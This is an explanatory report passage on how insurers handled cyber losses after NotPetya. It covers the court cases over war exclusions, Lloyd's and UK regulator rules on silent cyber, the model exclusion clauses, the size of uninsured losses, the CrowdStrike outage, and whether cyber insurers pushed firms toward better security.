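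The insurers would therefore have lost even if they had proved that Russia was responsible, so neither court had to decide whether it was. The trial judge also criticized the insurers because they knew that states had begun to carry out cyber attacks and could have changed the exclusion, but "did nothing". Moulder had warned UK insurers of much the same danger seven months before NotPetya. The appeal judges declined to say which cyber attacks the old exclusion might apply to. A court could well reach a different result if an army's own hackers attacked a power grid during an invasion.

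The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and its ruling might have set a precedent that courts across the country followed. The parties settled in January 2024, just before oral argument, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reported. The terms are confidential.

Mondelez's dispute produced even less law. The company lost about 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and claimed $100 million from Zurich. Eleven months later, Zurich denied the whole claim under a war exclusion very similar to Merck's, according to Garrie and Rosen (2019). Mondelez sued in Illinois in October 2018, arguing that insurers and courts had only applied such exclusions to conventional armed conflict. A jury trial began in October 2022. The Insurer's *Mondelez v Zurich* notes that people in the industry were somewhat surprised to hear arguments based on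 Webster's dictionary instead of the trade's own understanding of the terms. The two sides settled on October 27, the day they had expected the trial to close, so the jury never decided what "hostile" meant (Wood 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*).

A war exclusion with wording from the 1950s had failed to defeat a claim of more than a billion dollars. One state appeal ruling is weak precedent, and another court might have been more favorable to the insurers, but few insurers would want to depend on that. The obvious remedy was to write an exclusion that mentioned computers, and Insurance Journal reports that insurers began adding cyber exclusions to property and liability policies after the attack. An insurer that tried to apply an old exclusion to a loss caused by AI would have the same reason to write a new one.

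### What the supervisors required

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority had begun pressing insurers before NotPetya. It started reviewing the market in October 2015, proposed new expectations in November 2016, and published the final version, Supervisory Statement SS4/17, in July 2017, about a week after the attack. The timing was coincidental but probably helped the regulator get insurers' attention. After the consultation drew thirteen responses, the regulator clarified that its definition of cyber risk included accidents as well as attacks, according to Kennedys' *The management of cyber underwriting risk*. The definition therefore covers losses from a clerk deleting the wrong database.

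SS4/17 required insurers to estimate their silent exposure, hold enough capital for it and reduce the unintended part to a level their board had agreed, but it did not order them to exclude anything. The Prudential Regulation Authority allowed an insurer to provide cyber cover at no extra premium if its board confirmed that the possible losses had been comprehensively assessed. Boards also had to see the results of stress tests, including events severe enough to be expected only once in 200 years. One example was a cloud provider failure that affected many policyholders at once.

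By January 2019 the regulator was losing patience. Sweeney told chief executives that some insurers' own tests had put the possible loss from a cyber event on a par with that from a major US natural catastrophe. Most were confident that their reinsurers would pay their share of such a loss but could not always show why. Sweeney gave them until mid-2019 to produce an action plan with dates, and promised to coordinate with Lloyd's.

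Lloyd's of London is a market in which many separate insurers, known as syndicates, sell cover under common rules. It set deadlines for meeting the regulator's expectation. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019; Market Bulletin Y5258) required every policy to state clearly whether it covered cyber losses. For insurance against damage to the policyholder's own property, the rule applied to policies starting on or after January 1, 2020. Liability insurance and treaty reinsurance, which covers an insurer's whole portfolio of policies, were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021.

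Lloyd's required insurers to state in their policies whether cyber losses were covered. They could comply "by either excluding coverage or by providing affirmative coverage", so a syndicate could still cover hacking under its property policies and charge for it. If a country's law prevented an insurer from changing its wording, the insurer had to assume that the policy covered cyber losses when it added up its exposure.

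Dunn justified the rule on the grounds that customers, brokers and syndicates all have an interest in knowing what a policy covers, and cited the regulator's concern about unintended exposure. Like SS4/17, the bulletin does not discuss whether policyholders would protect their computers better.

The common deadline gave insurers less reason to fear losing customers to rivals whose policies stayed silent on cyber. After January 2020, a customer could not get silent cover back by moving from one Lloyd's syndicate to another, although it could still try insurers outside Lloyd's. US insurers had no equivalent order. New York's Cyber Insurance Risk Framework, which *Insuring Evolving Technology* (Lubin, 2021) describes as the first of its kind in the country, urged insurers to eliminate silent cyber but set no such deadline. Nobody has given insurers a similar order for AI. In June 2026, the trade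 body that drafts clauses for Lloyd's was still waiting for someone to request an AI wording, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026).

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026) gives a rough idea of how Lloyd's insurers chose between excluding and affirming cyber cover. For ordinary commercial property, it lists only exclusions, some of which give back a little cover. For directors' and officers' insurance, which Moulder thought could not reasonably exclude cyber, it lists clauses that affirm cover, with or without a limited exclusion. For employers' liability, it lists only clauses that affirm cover.

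The catalogue lists the available clauses, but not how often insurers use them. Insurers are free to change the wording or agree on something else, as Davison reminded them in *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses*. Lockton's *Cyber Property Damage* states that most property policies now contain cyber exclusions, and that insurers who write their own usually exclude at least as much as the milder of the two main model clauses. Lockton is a broker with an interest in selling cover for the excluded losses, but it also sees many policies.

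### What two model clauses leave covered

The two main clauses, both dating from November 2019, are the milder *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement* (2019), or LMA5400, and Lloyd's Market Association's stricter *Property Cyber and Data Exclusion*, or LMA5401. Both exclude loss that arises, even indirectly, from a "Cyber Act" or a "Cyber Incident". A Cyber Act is a malicious, criminal or unauthorised act involving a computer system. A Cyber Incident is an error in using or operating a computer system, or a failure of the system. A computer system can be anything from a server to a smartphone or microcontroller, regardless of who owns it.

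LMA5400 then restores two pieces of cover. It covers damage from a fire or explosion that directly results from a Cyber Incident, unless a Cyber Act was involved. If a storage device suffers physical damage that the policy covers, it also covers the cost of copying the data back from a backup. LMA5401 restores neither. The table applies both clauses to a factory whose property policy would otherwise have paid for each event listed.

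| Event at the factory | With LMA5400 | With LMA5401 |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers wipe its computers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hackers overheat a furnace, which cracks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hackers overheat a furnace, which starts a fire | Nothing | Nothing |
| A software error overheats a furnace, which cracks | Nothing | Nothing |
| A software error overheats a furnace, which starts a fire | Fire damage | Nothing |
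| An electrical fire destroys a server | The server, and copying data from a backup | The server only |

The third row shows the largest change. Under the 2001 clauses, an insurer that excluded viruses still paid for a fire that a virus caused. BMS gives the example of a German steel mill where attackers took over the control systems and the operators lost control of a blast furnace, causing what a government report called massive damage. A factory with either of the new clauses would have no property cover for a fire that hackers started this way.

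Even the cover that LMA5400 restores is narrower than it looks. The clause refers to physical damage to property, and Lockton reads it as excluding the income the factory loses while it is closed, which for a large plant can exceed the cost of repairs. The insurer and the factory also have to establish whether a bug or a hacker made the furnace overheat, and a fire may destroy the evidence.

The drafters had cyber in mind, but their definitions may already apply to much of AI. An AI system that controls a furnace is software running on a computer system, and if it misreads a sensor and overheats the furnace, that is arguably an error in operating the computer system. The insurer could then refuse to pay for the cracked furnace even if the policy had no AI exclusion. A new AI exclusion would therefore change less in property policies that contain these clauses than in general liability policies,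 where the older exclusions mostly concern data.

### State-backed attacks and the cyber policies themselves

Once its property insurer had added one of these clauses, a company that wanted protection against another NotPetya needed a separate cyber policy. The market for these policies was growing quickly, but in August 2022 Lloyd's narrowed them as well. Market Bulletin Y5381 required standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from March 31, 2023, to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyber attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. The concern was again accumulation. Turk (2024) explains in *State backed cyber attack wordings* that a state may launch such an attack to disrupt another state, so the attack may be designed to cause the widespread failures that insurers fear most.

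The Lloyd's Market Association had already published four model clauses. *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022), by the law firm Bradley, notes that they define war as the use of physical force, which avoids the argument over "hostile" that the Merck insurers lost. The definition also includes destruction of property ordered by a "local authority", but Bradley finds the scope of that term unclear. Hamas was not a sovereign state in the earlier rocket case, but a court might well decide that it was a local authority.

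Insurers wrote many variations, and by 2024 Lloyd's was sorting them into seven types. To see how they differ in practice, suppose Russia launched a second NotPetya as part of its war in Ukraine, and the malware again reached a drug company's computers in New Jersey.

The company would recover nothing under a Type 1 clause, which excludes every state-backed attack, or under Types 2 and 3, which exclude state-backed attacks that form part of a war. Type 4 would leave the company covered, because its computers are outside the countries at war. But Turk barred syndicates from using Type 4 in policies starting from January 1, 2025. A syndicate that wants to cover such losses now has to do so expressly, for example in a separate product. A company in Merck's position could therefore have its loss excluded from its property policy because it came from a cyber attack, and from its cyber policy because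 the attack was part of a war.

If the attack had nothing to do with a war but brought much of Ukraine to a halt, Type 2 would exclude the company's loss in New Jersey, while Type 3 would exclude only losses inside Ukraine. Type 5 is similar but sets a different threshold for how badly the attack must affect a country, based on broad damage to infrastructure and whether the state responds with force. A buyer comparing two cyber policies at similar prices might easily miss these differences.

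All of these clauses also require someone to establish that a state was behind the attack. In 2022, Lloyd's told insurers to set out in the policy how the parties would decide this. Merck and its insurers disagreed about who was responsible for NotPetya, but the New Jersey courts could leave the question open because the old exclusion did not apply either way. A court could not avoid the question so easily under the new clauses. Attackers hide their identity, and a government that knows who they are may choose not to say, so an insurer could still spend years in court over these clauses, even though Lloyd's introduced them to make cover clearer.

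## Where the excluded cyber losses went

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers after NotPetya. If they had excluded cyber losses, as most property insurers now do, Merck would have depended on a cyber policy. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* reports that large US companies buy about $120 million of cyber cover on average, which would have paid less than a tenth of Merck's claim. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for banking and insurance supervisors, cites an anecdotal figure of around $750 million for the most cover a company can buy, which would have paid about half.

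Merck's loss was exceptional, and a company that lost $20 million might well recover most of it from a cyber policy. The effect of the exclusions therefore depends on how many firms bought cyber policies and which losses those policies cover.

### The growth of cyber insurance

The exclusions seem to have removed most of the silent exposure, at least in the UK. In a 2022 stress test, the Prudential Regulation Authority asked insurers to estimate their losses from a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a widespread ransomware attack. Currat and colleagues report that silent cover accounted for about 7% of gross losses in each scenario, far less than in the 2019 test. Bermuda had made less progress, and its regulator found in 2025 that half of the insurance groups there still had some silent exposure.

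Meanwhile, the market for separate cyber policies grew quickly. US insurers have had to report their cyber business to the NAIC since 2015, and *The supply of cyber risk insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2024) uses these reports to separate standalone policies from cover sold in packages. The table gives the paper's figures for standalone policies, with the average premium calculated from the other two columns.

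| Year | Standalone policies | Premium | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 70,000 | $0.49 billion | $7,000 |
| 2018 | 120,000 | $1.11 billion | $9,300 |
| 2020 | 200,000 | $1.64 billion | $8,200 |
| 2021 | 260,000 | $3.13 billion | $12,000 |
| 2022 | 340,000 | $5.09 billion | $15,000 |

Standalone premium tripled between 2020 and 2022, but the number of policies rose by only 70%. At the 2020 average, the extra policies would have brought in about $1.1 billion. The other $2.3 billion of growth came from a higher average premium, mostly because insurers raised prices after a surge in ransomware during the pandemic. (Some buyers may also have been larger, or have changed their limits.)

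The growth reflects a shift toward policies that cover more, as well as higher prices. According to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), the premium of US-based insurers rose from $2.75 billion to $7.26 billion over those two years, while the total number of policies fell from 4.02 million to 3.91 million. The total fell because most policies were packages with a small amount of cyber cover, and these became less common. Standalone policies, which usually cover more, became much more common.

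It is hard to say how much of this growth the exclusions caused. Lloyd's first deadline for clear wording came in January 2020, just before the ransomware surge, and either could have led companies to seek cyber cover. The older US exclusions offer slightly better evidence. Currat and colleagues attribute North America's early lead in cyber insurance to laws that made companies disclose data breaches and to general policies that stopped covering breach response. North America still accounts for about two-thirds of the world's cyber premium. On this account, exclusions created demand for replacement cover, but in a country where the law had just made the excluded loss more expensive.

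US cyber premium mostly stopped growing after 2022. Including foreign surplus-lines insurers, it was $9.69 billion in 2022, $9.84 billion in 2023 and $9.14 billion in 2024, the first fall on record. It recovered to about $9.46 billion in 2025, according to Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). Falling prices explain much of the slowdown. The NAIC cites an estimate by the broker Howden that global rates had fallen 22% from their peak in mid-2022. Swiss Re puts the global fall at about 13% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026, and projects worldwide premium of $16.4 billion for 2026. In the United States, prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in the first quarter of 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

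The number of US cyber policies rose by a third in 2025, to 5.84 million, but most of the new ones were endorsements that add a little cyber cover to another policy. Based on Hinton's figures, endorsements make up 63% of cyber policies but 4% of the premium, or about $80 a year each. Insurers incurred 19 cents in claims and defence costs for every dollar of that premium. A dentist with one of these endorsements counts as a cyber policyholder but might have only enough cover to hire a lawyer and notify patients.

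Across all types of cyber policy, US-based insurers incurred losses equal to 53% of premium in 2025, or about $4 billion. That is only about $1 billion more than insurers worldwide lost to NotPetya.

### Firms without cover, and firms with too little

Swiss Re estimates that cyber insurance is bought by 60–70% of large companies, 40–50% of mid-sized ones, 10–20% of small and medium-sized ones and 5–10% of the very smallest. Swiss Re sells reinsurance and benefits if the market grows, but it has data on about 70% of the global market. The ranges are rough, and it is unclear whether they include firms whose only cyber cover is a cheap endorsement.

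This pattern fits the model in which a small firm prefers to go uninsured because it can lose no more than its assets, but there are simpler explanations. In a 2024 survey by the reinsurer Munich Re, which Currat and colleagues cite, 33% of respondents gave price as a reason for not buying cyber insurance, 26% had not known it existed and 23% did not understand it. Among executives of businesses with revenue under $1 million, 34% had never heard of it. Small firms may also have to spend money on security before an insurer will accept them. An owner who does not know that cyber insurance exists is unlikely to notice a new cyber exclusion in a property policy, and so will not replace the cover or take more care.

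Insured firms often recover most of an ordinary loss. The broker Willis studied 5,500 claims from 2013 to 2026 and found that insurance covered more than 95% of the average data breach loss and 90% of the average loss to the policyholder's own business, according to CIR Magazine's *Insurance covers majority of cyber breach losses*. Willis sells cyber insurance, and a sample of claims leaves out uninsured firms and losses that policyholders never reported because they knew the policy excluded them.

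The NAIC's claim counts look much worse. In 2024, US insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without paying anything and only 9,941 with a payment. Over a third of the unpaid claims were on excess policies, which pay only after a loss has used up the policy beneath them, so many of these were probably notices sent in case the loss grew. But even on primary policies, which pay first, insurers closed 65% of claims without a payment. Some of those losses must have been smaller than the retention and others outside the policy's terms. The counts do not separate the two, so they cannot show how often insurers refuse claims that customers expected them to pay.

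Large companies have a different problem, which is that a single loss can far exceed the limit of a cyber policy. Swiss Re's database contains an average of ten losses a year above $120 million over the past five years. UnitedHealth, the US health insurer, put the cost of a 2024 attack at $2.87 billion, about 650 times the average cost of a data breach. The largest limit available may be $750 million, which would have covered about a quarter of that cost, and a policy at the average US limit would have covered 4%.

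### The insured share of all cyber losses

The usual estimate is that insurance covers about 1% of the world's cyber losses. The estimate in the NAIC's 2026 report comes from Currat and colleagues, who took it from a 2023 report by the Global Federation of Insurance Associations, a trade body. The federation started with $0.95 trillion of losses and subtracted the claims insurers had paid. Commercial Risk's *Trillion-dollar global protection gaps identified by GFIA report* gives those claims as $0.06 trillion, or $60 billion, but that would be about four times the cyber premium insurers collected worldwide in 2024. The intended figure was probably $6 billion, which gives an insured share of 0.6%.

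Worldwide cyber premium was $15.3 billion in 2024. If insurers elsewhere paid out about half of their premium, as US insurers did, claims came to roughly $8 billion. The total loss is much less certain than the claims. Currat and colleagues found estimates ranging from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about how to count indirect harm, such as a damaged reputation. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the costliest in UK history, cost an estimated $2.5 billion. Losses of $10 trillion would equal 4,000 such attacks every year, which is hard to believe even after allowing for millions of small losses.

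The conclusion does not depend much on the total. If cyber losses were only $100 billion a year, a tenth of the lowest estimate, cyber insurers would still pay only about 8% of them. An official quoted in Eurofi's *Insurance protection gaps* (2025) said the uninsured share may be over 95%, and a much more precise figure may not be possible. These calculations leave out the cyber losses that crime and property insurers still pay.

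The 1% figure is also a poor measure of what the exclusions did, because insurers never covered most of these losses. No property insurer was paying for stolen trade secrets or for customers' lost trust in a shop. NotPetya is a better guide. Insurers paid about $3 billion of the roughly $10 billion in damage, including about $2.7 billion under policies not written for cyber. If those policies had all contained today's exclusions and nobody had bought more cyber insurance in response, the insured share would have fallen from around 30% to 3%. This calculation relies on rough loss estimates and one unusual attack, but it suggests that exclusions can shift substantial losses from insurers to policyholders when an event hits large companies with broad property cover.

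Companies may not bear all of the rest themselves. The German mobile phone insurer Einhaus filed for insolvency in August 2025, after a ransomware attack in 2023 had encrypted its contracts and billing data. When a company fails, some of the loss passes to its creditors and customers. Patients whose medical records leak are harmed even if the hospital survives, and they may have more trouble getting compensation if it is uninsured. There seems to be no good estimate of how uninsured cyber losses divide among the companies attacked, their customers and the public.

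### Losses that neither policy covers

Some losses, most clearly physical damage, are uninsured even when a company has both a property policy and a cyber policy. Cyber policies generally exclude physical damage and bodily injury because property and liability insurers traditionally covered them. Once the property insurer adds an exclusion like LMA5401, neither policy covers a factory furnace that cracks after a cyberattack. Insurers have since developed cyber physical damage insurance to fill this gap, but a company has to know about the gap to buy it.

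Infrastructure failures are similar. Cyber policies often exclude disruption to electricity grids, undersea cables and other shared systems, and Currat and colleagues note that buyers understand these exclusions particularly poorly. If a hacker disables a regional power company and a supermarket's freezers fail, the supermarket's cyber insurer will typically pay only if the attack affected the supermarket's own systems. Its property insurer may deny the claim under its cyber exclusion. The supermarket would then have to sue the power company or bear the cost of the spoiled food itself.

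State-backed attacks can also fall outside both policies because of the war clauses that Lloyd's required. At least one insurer, Canopius, sells separate cover for cyber war.

Fraud is much more common than any of these. The FBI has recorded more than $17 billion of US losses from fraudulent business emails over the past decade, according to the NAIC. If a criminal poses as a supplier and persuades a clerk to pay a false invoice, the criminal may not have broken into a computer, and many cyber policies exclude the loss or pay only a small part of it. A crime policy may cover it instead. A company can therefore be uninsured because it bought the wrong policy, and the same could easily happen with AI.

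### The CrowdStrike outage

Cover for income lost when a supplier's systems fail is not standard in cyber policies, and it often applies only to suppliers named in the policy. These limits mattered to thousands of companies on July 19, 2024, when CrowdStrike, a US security firm, sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. There had been no attack, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

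Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services for insurers, estimated within days that the outage had cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected cyber insurance to cover 10–20% of that, about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. The companies, which are among the largest and best insured in the United States, would bear the other $4.3 billion or more. Because this was an early estimate based on modelling, the true insured share could be well outside 10–20%. The estimate also left out smaller companies, which are less likely to have insurance, and the time that stranded passengers lost.

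A company with cyber insurance could still recover little of its loss because of waiting periods, retentions and limits. Suppose a supplier's failure costs an airline $10 million a day for three days. The airline's policy covers lost income only after a 12-hour wait, has a $5 million retention and pays at most $10 million for a supplier's failure. The wait removes $5 million from the $30 million loss, and the retention removes another $5 million. The insurer then pays $10 million of the remaining $20 million, a third of the total loss. A bank with the same policy and daily loss would receive nothing if it repaired its computers in ten hours.

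CrowdStrike's faulty software crashed the airline's own computers, so the airline might also have to argue about whose system failed. If the policy had a higher limit for failures of the airline's systems than for failures of a supplier's, the answer could change the payout by several million dollars. If the policy covered only attacks, the airline would get nothing either way.

Even before the exclusions, a property policy might not have paid for this outage, because the computers were undamaged and many policies covered lost income only after physical damage. The model clauses removed any doubt by excluding losses from a failure of a computer system. The outage is therefore better evidence of the limits of cyber policies than of how much coverage the property exclusions took away.

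For insurers, CrowdStrike was a fairly mild event. They have begun to examine how much worse real events could have been by varying their length or the number of systems they reached. An attacker who used the same route to wipe 8.5 million computers would have caused far larger claims, many for data that restarting a machine would not restore.

### Why insurers limit how much cover they sell

Insurers worry so much about shared failures because they can concentrate losses in a single year. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 cyber policies, each with a 2% annual chance of a $1 million loss. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $35 million, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve beyond its premiums. Now suppose that all 1,000 customers depend on one cloud provider, which fails in one year out of 50 and costs each of them $1 million.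 The expected annual loss is still $20 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the year the provider fails.

To be sure of paying claims, the insurer needs close to $1 billion of capital. If investors want an 8% return, that capital costs the insurer about $80 million a year, four times the expected losses. Customers would have to pay around $100,000 each for cover against an average loss of $20,000, and few would. The insurer can exclude failures of the cloud provider, set low limits on them, or sell fewer policies. Accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes many claims at once, therefore leads insurers to remove from cyber policies some of the same losses that worried property insurers.

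Cyber losses also have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme losses are common enough for a few of them to dominate the total. An insurer can see years of ordinary claims and still know little about the one that could bankrupt it. Eling and colleagues argue that cyber combines heavy tails with two other problems: nobody knows the true odds, partly because attackers keep changing their methods, and outside investors cannot easily tell whether an insurer has chosen its customers well. Investors therefore charge a lot for capital, and insurers rely on money from within their own corporate group.

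Eling and colleagues tested this using a 2017 US tax reform that made it more expensive for American insurers to reinsure with sister companies abroad, mainly in Bermuda. The growth rate of cyber premiums at the insurers most affected by the tax fell by 14% in 2018, 30% in 2019 and 22% in 2020, relative to other insurers. The study found no significant effect on other kinds of insurance. If demand alone had determined how much cyber cover insurers sold, a tax on reinsurance within their own groups should have made little difference.

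Buyers paid for this uncertainty. Between 2015 and 2022, the median standalone cyber insurer charged $2.29 in premium for each dollar of losses, while the median for the broader class of liability insurance that includes these policies was $1.09. But the study period ended with prices near their peak, and insurers have since competed hard for customers. Currat and colleagues think weak demand now explains more of the gap than a shortage of supply does. Insurers are keen to sell a $10 million policy to a well-run manufacturer, but they are still reluctant to give thousands of manufacturers full cover against the failure of the same cloud provider.

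Reinsurance makes it somewhat easier for insurers to offer cyber cover. Insurers passed roughly 50–75% of global cyber premium to reinsurers between 2022 and 2024. Under most reinsurance contracts for cyber, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premium and the same share of the losses, so an insurer that keeps 40% needs much less capital to cover the same number of customers. Reinsurers also see claims from many insurers, which helps them estimate how likely losses are.

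Reinsurers cannot diversify cyber risk as well as storm risk, because a faulty software update can reach the United States and Japan within minutes, while a hurricane in Florida does not damage houses in Japan. The five largest reinsurers also take about 62% of reinsured cyber premium, according to the NAIC, so if one or two withdrew, many insurers would have to cut their own limits. Some insurers have turned to catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. They sold more than $1.3 billion of cyber bonds in 2025, less than half the cost of the UnitedHealth attack.

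Governments bear a small part of the extreme risk. The UK's terrorism reinsurer, Pool Re, has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018, and the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program can pay for a cyber attack if the government certifies it as terrorism. Neither would help after an accident like the CrowdStrike outage. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, argues that private reinsurers cannot overcome these limits and proposes a separate federal programme to share cyber losses once the industry's total passes a set amount. The government's liability would be capped, and it could recover money afterwards. The programme would focus on risks that insurers already cover, so companies would still have no protection against excluded losses.

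## Whether cyber insurers made firms more secure

When a company replaces its excluded cover with a cyber policy, the new insurer has to pay if hackers break in. The insurer therefore has a reason to ask about passwords and backups, and it could refuse to sell the policy until the answers are good enough. Cyber insurers rarely did this until about 2020, but they became much stricter when ransomware, malware that locks a firm's files until it pays, began to cost them large sums. The protections they then demanded probably do prevent attacks, but it is hard to say how many firms adopted them because of insurance. No study seems to compare attack rates at otherwise similar insured and uninsured firms.

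### What insurers asked before 2020

Romanosky and colleagues (2019) analysed 235 filings that insurers had made with US state regulators, which publicly record what insurers ask applicants and how they set prices. According to Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, the study found that application forms collected only basic information about technical systems and that 45% of the pricing formulas left out security. Under such a formula, two otherwise identical shops would pay the same premium even if only one encrypted its customers' card numbers. The policies barely changed between 2007 and 2017.

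Underwriters often assessed large companies in meetings or phone calls instead of on a form, because brokers pushed them to, according to nine Lloyd's underwriters interviewed by Woods and Moore. Applicants left some questions unanswered. One underwriter said that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on, so the insurer would not know how many of its customers relied on the same one. The underwriters gave discounts for good security overall but could not say what any single protection was worth. Nine interviews are a small sample, but 15 interviews with insurance professionals in Sweden produced similar findings. Insurers there described discounts for good security, but some did not give them in practice.

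Insurers had little influence over a company's security once they had issued its policy. In an unusual case, Columbia Casualty refused to pay a claim from Cottage Health, a hospital operator. Cottage Health had left systems on their factory settings and used software too old to receive security patches, despite stating otherwise in its application. Many people in the market thought Cottage Health should have negotiated the relevant terms out of its policy.

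Talesh's 2025 book *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* draws on 70 interviews and eight industry conferences. Insurers gave new customers access to staff training, security scans and consultants, but more than one risk manager estimated that fewer than 10% of customers used these services. Some feared that the insurer would use what it learned to reject a later claim. Others thought the services were poor. Premiums limit what insurers can provide, and one security expert pointed out that an insurer cannot put $120,000 of protection into a $20,000 policy.

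A former security chief told Talesh about a company that corrected its insurance application. The year before, someone had answered yes to questions about whether the company had a written security plan, a response plan and annual risk assessments, without knowing if this was true. The company changed the answers to no and expected to pay more, but the insurer lowered the premium without asking any questions.

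Talesh concludes that insurers were largely symbolic regulators. However, many of the quoted interviews date from 2019, just before the market changed, and the 10% figure for use of the services is an impression, not a count.

MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, reached a similar conclusion from 53 interviews between July 2020 and January 2021. Most insurers had used neither financial rewards nor security obligations to improve their customers' practices. Of the interviewees, 33 worked in or around the insurance industry. People tend to exaggerate the good their own industry does, so these interviewees' disappointment is fairly convincing.

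Competition explains much of this. According to Woods and Moore, brokers took applicants to whichever insurer had the least demanding process. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they had little to gain from a cheaper policy with stricter conditions. A wholesale broker told Talesh that each new competitor led insurers to drop another question from the form. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, only 15% said that global attacks such as WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak that year, had a moderate or significant effect on underwriting, and 45% saw no effect.

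Payment card networks avoid this problem by setting one security standard for all merchants and threatening to cut off those that ignore it. Woods and Moore think insurers would probably break competition law if they enforced a joint standard in the same way.

### The ransomware surge

Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that ransomware ended two decades in which the market favoured the insurers with the lowest standards and prices. MacColl and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransom payment rose from about $84,000 in late 2019 to $220,000 in early 2021. The ransom was often the smaller part of the total cost. In 2016, a public utility in Lansing, Michigan, paid attackers $25,000, but its response and recovery cost about $2.4 million.

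Insurers raised prices and began to turn applicants away. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the insurance broker Marsh, lists 12 protections and warns that a firm deficient in any of them was more likely to be refused coverage. The best known is multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Others are tested backups, which let a firm restore its files without paying a ransom, and endpoint detection, software that monitors laptops and servers for suspicious activity.

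The attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, shows why insurers cared about logins. Attackers entered its network with a stolen password for an unused account and demanded a ransom on May 7, 2021. The company shut its pipeline, which led to fuel shortages in the eastern United States, and paid $4.4 million. It had $15 million of cyber insurance, but this had evidently not led it to close the account or protect it properly. An insurer that required MFA for every remote login might well have prevented the attack.

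An insurer's refusal to cover a firm gives it a much stronger reason to act than a discount does. Suppose multi-factor authentication (MFA) would cost a manufacturer $40,000 a year, and its cyber policy costs $100,000. A 10% discount would save it only $10,000, so it would not install MFA. But if it values the policy at $50,000 more than the price, and no insurer will cover it without MFA, paying $40,000 to keep the policy is worthwhile. The threat fails if any insurer will sell the same policy without the condition. Marsh McLennan reports that some firms found cover nearly impossible to buy during the surge, so the threat was probably credible.

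Insurers could also cut their claims by dropping insecure customers, which would not make any firm safer. A fall in one insurer's claims is therefore weak evidence of better security. Corvus, a US insurer that scans networks for weaknesses that ransomware gangs exploit, reported such a fall. It said the scans led to a 65% drop in ransomware claims from April to September 2020, according to MacColl and colleagues.

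Corvus reported that figure itself, without a comparison group, and may have turned away some of the riskiest applicants. Still, ransomware attacks were increasing at the time, and the explanation is plausible. Gangs often look for victims by scanning the internet for exposed systems, so an insurer that runs a similar scan first can warn its customer.

Adoption figures are no more conclusive. In Marsh McLennan's data, 82% of firms had advanced endpoint security, but only 53% aimed to fix critical software flaws within a week, and only 24% aimed to fix the next most serious class that quickly. These firms had completed a security questionnaire for an insurance broker, so they were probably better protected than average. Without earlier figures for the same firms, nobody can tell how much changed during the surge. Firms also had other reasons to install MFA, including the news about Colonial.

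Boomhower's study of Texas oil producers suggests a better test. Cyber policies usually run for a year, and their renewal dates have little to do with ransomware, so for a few months some firms faced insurers' new demands while otherwise similar firms did not. A researcher with insurers' records could compare how quickly the two groups adopted MFA and how often attackers got in, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

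### Which protections prevent attacks

Insurers' demands could reduce losses only if the protections they required worked. Marsh McLennan compared firms' questionnaire answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including incidents that firms reported to their insurer but that caused no insured loss. For each protection, it calculated the share of firms that had a claim, then divided the figure for firms without the protection by the figure for firms with it. A ratio above 1 suggests the protection helps.

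Hardening tools, which automatically enforce secure settings on a firm's computers, had the highest ratio, 5.58. Most insurers had been stressing endpoint detection, MFA and control over administrator accounts instead. But 96% of firms already had hardening tools, so requiring them would have changed little.

The ratio also depends heavily on the few firms without the tools. Suppose the sample contained 1,000 firms and 5% of those with the tools had a claim. A ratio of 5.58 would then come from about 11 claims among the 40 firms without the tools. With six claims, the ratio would be 3.

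The results for MFA were mixed. The ratio was 1.25 for firms that required MFA for all remote logins but 0.85 for firms that required it for administrator accounts, which means the second group had slightly more claims than firms without that requirement. Firms that used MFA for remote logins, administrator accounts and their most sensitive data had a ratio of 1.44, so they were about 30% less likely to have a claim. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA works only when a firm applies it broadly. That may be right, but firms with more to steal are more likely both to install MFA and to attract hackers, which would make MFA look less useful than it is.

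A later Marsh McLennan study found more modest effects. Firms that regularly rehearse their breach response were 13% less likely to have a material incident, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*. Phishing-resistant MFA reduced the likelihood of a breach by 9% compared with standard MFA, according to TechIntelPro. Rehearsals mainly help after a break-in, so part of the 13% is probably due to other differences between firms that rehearse and firms that don't.

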